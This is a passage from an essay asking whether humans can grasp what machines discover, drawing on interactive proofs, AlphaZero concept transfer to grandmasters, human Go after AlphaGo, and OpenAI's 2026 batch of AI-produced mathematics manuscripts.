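4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, such as 4. The false answer gives 94. The checker then puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 4 into the original formula, gets 74 and knows that the prover lied.

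With 300 unknowns, this takes 300 rounds. Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and showed that a checker can test every claim in PSPACE in much the same way.

Being convinced is very different from understanding. The checker ends up with a list of random numbers and correct answers, which give no hint of why White wins. The color-blind man learns that the balls differ but not what the difference looks like. He would learn nothing more from a recording of the conversation, because he could have produced an identical one alone by writing down his own coin tosses.

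The method also requires a precise claim, stated in terms the checker already understands. If Colin McGinn is right that our minds are cognitively closed to the theory of consciousness, we couldn't form the concepts needed to state that theory, so the aliens couldn't use the method to convince us of it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became much better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

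The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They compared the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network along the line of play it preferred with the activity along lines it rejected. They looked for simple patterns that were consistently stronger in the preferred line, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

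They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that seldom found the right move in positions where the concept mattered, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers also dropped concepts that they could describe at least as well using patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

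The human pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are among the best players in the world. Each player tried four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

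| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They also note that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule this out.

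The players' comments suggest they understood at least some of the moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defenses around Black's king. That weakness would later let White give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn move it provoked.

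It is less clear whether anyone grasped the concept itself. The researchers admit that what its puzzles have in common isn't obvious, and they can describe the concept only roughly. The grandmaster who studied it went from zero out of four correct to two out of four.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that one player seems not to have learned. It involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first round but missed it in one from the last. The researchers suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that the player needed more examples. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

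The earlier version concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That goes further than the evidence, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a machine had already learned. Many of the rejected patterns were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position. But if some were ideas that no human could learn, this experiment would not have shown it.

AlphaZero may also be unusually easy for humans to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, even though it never saw a human game. A program that represented chess in a completely different way might be much harder to learn from.

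### Human Go after AlphaGo

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals soon began to study with such programs.

To find out whether it helped, Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. If KataGo's move would have given a 55 percent chance and the player's gave 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

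The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began departing earlier in the game from known sequences of moves.

The professionals seem to have learned something general about the game, rather than only memorizing the programs' moves. About 40 percent of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues excluded these, the remaining moves had still improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so memorized sequences would no longer have helped much, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations. These tests can't show whether the players could explain what they had learned.

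*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while other players did.

But the improvement was modest. In another study described in the same review, the improvement leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating at no more than 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. By the usual formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600.

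Some of that gap comes from how much the programs calculate, which no teacher can pass on. The rest may be knowledge that people haven't learned yet or can't learn. Professionals have had less than a decade to study these programs, and the programs mostly show them good moves and winning chances without explaining why.

### Proofs that machines produce

Computers have helped prove theorems for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They supposed that some map needed five colors and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that each arrangement could be replaced by a simpler one, giving a smaller map that also needed five colors. This was impossible,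 because they had started with the smallest.

Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof of the four color theorem because nobody could check it by hand. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written a version that a computer could verify from beginning to end, which largely settled whether it was correct. People can understand the strategy and follow any single case, but no one has found a simple reason why all the cases work out.

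Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an AI system had produced most of the mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372, and that it considered 63 percent of those 372 fully solved. About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

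Some of the other proofs were wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

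Even a proof that passes Lean's check may not prove what people think it does. If someone translated "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" into Lean but forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

A different mismatch affected OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the computer-checked Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution. If so, a mathematician reading the paper could be confident that the problem has been solved but still be studying an argument that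 no computer has checked.

Understanding has been harder than checking. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, has simplified his own work, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands it (72news.ru's *FT* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times article). Mathematicians may therefore already be able to use this result without understanding why it holds.

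There is also evidence that people can catch up. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had found in September. OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture. Four hours later, Kogler posted his paper, which he says is much better.

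His experience suggests that some of the manuscripts are hard to read because they are badly written, not because their ideas are beyond people. OpenAI calls them raw research data. Mathematicians can also take years to absorb a difficult proof by another human. Experts needed about three years to work through the details of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. So a few weeks of confusion about hundreds of papers is weak evidence of a ceiling on human understanding.

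### What would count as a truth closed to us

These cases show that people can learn some things that machines discovered first. But humans invented chess and Go, so every idea in them concerns pieces and rules that people already understand. OpenAI's model works on questions that mathematicians can state. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made a similar point after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic said in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI. She called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. A mind that developed its own science from scratch might be much harder to follow.

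Our difficulty in understanding a truth would not by itself show that a more capable mind could understand it, because some truths may have no explanation that any mind could grasp. In 1936 Kurt Gödel pointed out that even the shortest proof of a short theorem can be enormously long. If we could always calculate a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. No computer can do this for a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, so any method of calculating a limit will give one that is too low for some theorem. New axioms can make some of these proofs far shorter. But if the only proof that even the best machines had was a huge list of cases, they would not grasp why the theorem held either.

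A stronger candidate would be a result that met all of these conditions:

- **It is true.** A computer has checked the proof, and people agree that it proves the right statement. For a scientific theory, the predictions are reliably correct.
- **There is something to grasp.** When machines of different designs study an explanation of it, they become able to solve new problems that they couldn't solve before.
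- **People don't learn it.** Generations of able people study the same explanation, in many versions and with the best tools and teachers, and get no better at those problems.
- **Speed and memory don't explain the difference.** Machines still learn it when researchers limit them to human reading speed and working memory.

The last condition matters because David Deutsch accepts that other minds could be faster or remember more. If slowed-down machines could still learn what people couldn't, the claim that humans are universal explainers would be hard to defend.

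Nobody has run a test that could find a ceiling on human understanding. The experiment with AlphaZero comes closest, since machines and grandmasters studied the same concepts, but the grandmasters had only a few puzzles and limited time. Researchers would have to concentrate on the ideas that machines learned and people didn't, and keep trying to teach those ideas to people.
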